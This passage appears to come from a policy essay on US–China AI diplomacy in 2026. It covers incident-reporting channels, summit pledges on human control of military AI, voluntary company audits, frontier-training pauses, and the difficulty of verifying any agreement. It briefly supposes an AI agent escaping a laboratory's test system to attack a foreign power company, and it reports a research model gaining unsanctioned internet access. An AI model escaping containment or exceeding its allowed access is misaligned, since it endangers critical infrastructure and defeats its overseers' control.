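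The fact sheet did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear what each side would tell the other. This gap is serious. Suppose an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory's test system and broke into a Chinese power company. A quick message from Washington could persuade Beijing that the break-in was an accident and not an attack. But the laboratory would first have to tell American officials about the escape, and they would then have to decide to admit it to a rival, with no agreed rule requiring them to do so.

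Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, set a limit on the talks almost at once, writing that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Bessent was a little more ambitious in a speech on 10 November. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he says he expects the two sides to share good methods for testing advanced models before release. This would be more useful than the channel alone, because it could prevent some accidents. Under the 2013 model, sharing these methods should also be fairly safe, since the methods do not reveal how capable anyone's models are.

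Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, at a summit in Shenzhen, the same day the new American rule on renting chips abroad took effect. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more kinds of military action but, as Bessent described it, is vaguer. He did not say what counts as "major" or "involved", and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how it will work.

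The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention this agreement. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. It presents this as Xi's own proposal and reports no reply from Trump. The military understanding may well exist, since governments often leave things out of these accounts, but the only evidence for it so far is one American official's statement.

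None of these agreements requires either country to train fewer models, buy fewer chips or wait before a release. The theory of race dynamics would predict roughly this, since each side would be reluctant to slow down. The talks also fit a less gloomy explanation, that governments that had barely spoken about AI began with the easiest subjects. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) quotes a consultant who expected the two sides to start with farm trade because it is easier than AI or chips. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and a definition of an incident would be a modest sign of progress.

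### Commitments and pauses by American companies

American companies went further in 2026 than either government. On 29 September, they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with Trump. In December, the White House set deadlines for six of them: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), each agreed to form an internal safety team and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

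A joint commitment like this deals with one part of the race problem. A company that pays for an audit alone may lose time to its competitors, but it loses much less if they all do the same. But the six companies can walk away from the accord, and no Chinese company has signed it. Its deadlines also concern who checks a company's work and do not limit how fast the company trains its models.

Two companies temporarily held back work on their frontier models. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend).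 He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the public until its filters against misuse improved.

Anthropic's decision is the more interesting of the two, because a company that had just had an accident would have to stop anyway. Under a strict version of race theory, a leading company with a close rival should not voluntarily give up six weeks. Anthropic accepted the delay even though OpenAI's best model ranked just behind its own that month. Six weeks is a sixth to a third of China's probable lag, but America's overall lead would shrink by less than six weeks because OpenAI and Google did not announce the same delay.

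However, the pause probably did Anthropic little harm and brought little benefit. The company's smaller-scale research continued throughout. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) estimated that the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The episode therefore shows that a leading company can pause briefly on its own without much harm to itself, but not that it could do the same with a long pause, which the theory predicts competition would prevent.

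The American calls to slow down did not persuade China to join them either. Altman and Elon Musk had both supported Amodei's first call to pace the frontier in September, which a columnist in The Straits Times called "incredibly hollow". Beijing dismissed the accompanying warnings about human extinction as "fearmongering". In the worked example, though, the important question is whether China speeds up in response to American pauses. By early December there had been too little time and too little pausing to tell.

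### Do different aims make an agreement easier?

If China mainly wants to spread AI through its economy, it would give up less than the United States by agreeing to limits on superintelligence. A government with no AGI programme gives up almost nothing by promising not to start one, and the country's factories could keep using the models they have. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke find strong interest in China in cooperating on AI's risks, and Xi has called for human control of AI at two summits in a row.

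But if China gives up little by making a promise, that promise is also less valuable to the United States, unless Americans can check that China is keeping it. China could use at least some of the chips that run its AI agents to train a frontier model, which makes checking harder and so makes an agreement harder to reach. Civilian nuclear power raises a similar problem, because the plants that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Inspectors would have to see what Chinese data centres were doing as well as how many there were, and American companies would have to let inspectors into their data centres too.

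If the United States and China agreed to stop training larger models now, the freeze would also favor the United States, because its models would remain the best in the world. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that this was the purpose, and they might demand chips in return, or an end to the restrictions on renting them. The US government has shown no interest in such a trade.

The two governments also fear different things. Chen Yixin's main fear was political instability, while many of the Americans who want to slow down fear that humans will lose control of AI. If the two sides signed an agreement against "dangerous AI", one could take the phrase to mean deepfakes and rumours and the other runaway self-improvement. The delegations in Geneva talked past each other, which shows how talks can go wrong before they reach the substance.

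Shared wording can hide differences between the two governments for a while. Liu's *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing* compares their accounts of the May summit and finds that they used the same phrase to mean different things. In a smaller example, the White House said both countries had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese foreign ministry would say only that it respected Trump's choice, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). Two months later, the official Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting still used "artificial intelligence".

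The two countries' different aims probably make narrow agreements easier and broad ones harder. Both governments fear AI-assisted cyberattacks and a machine starting a war, and they can exchange warnings about these without agreeing on what AGI is or who wants it. Limits on training would be harder to agree on, because each side would have to trust or verify the other's account of what its data centres are for.
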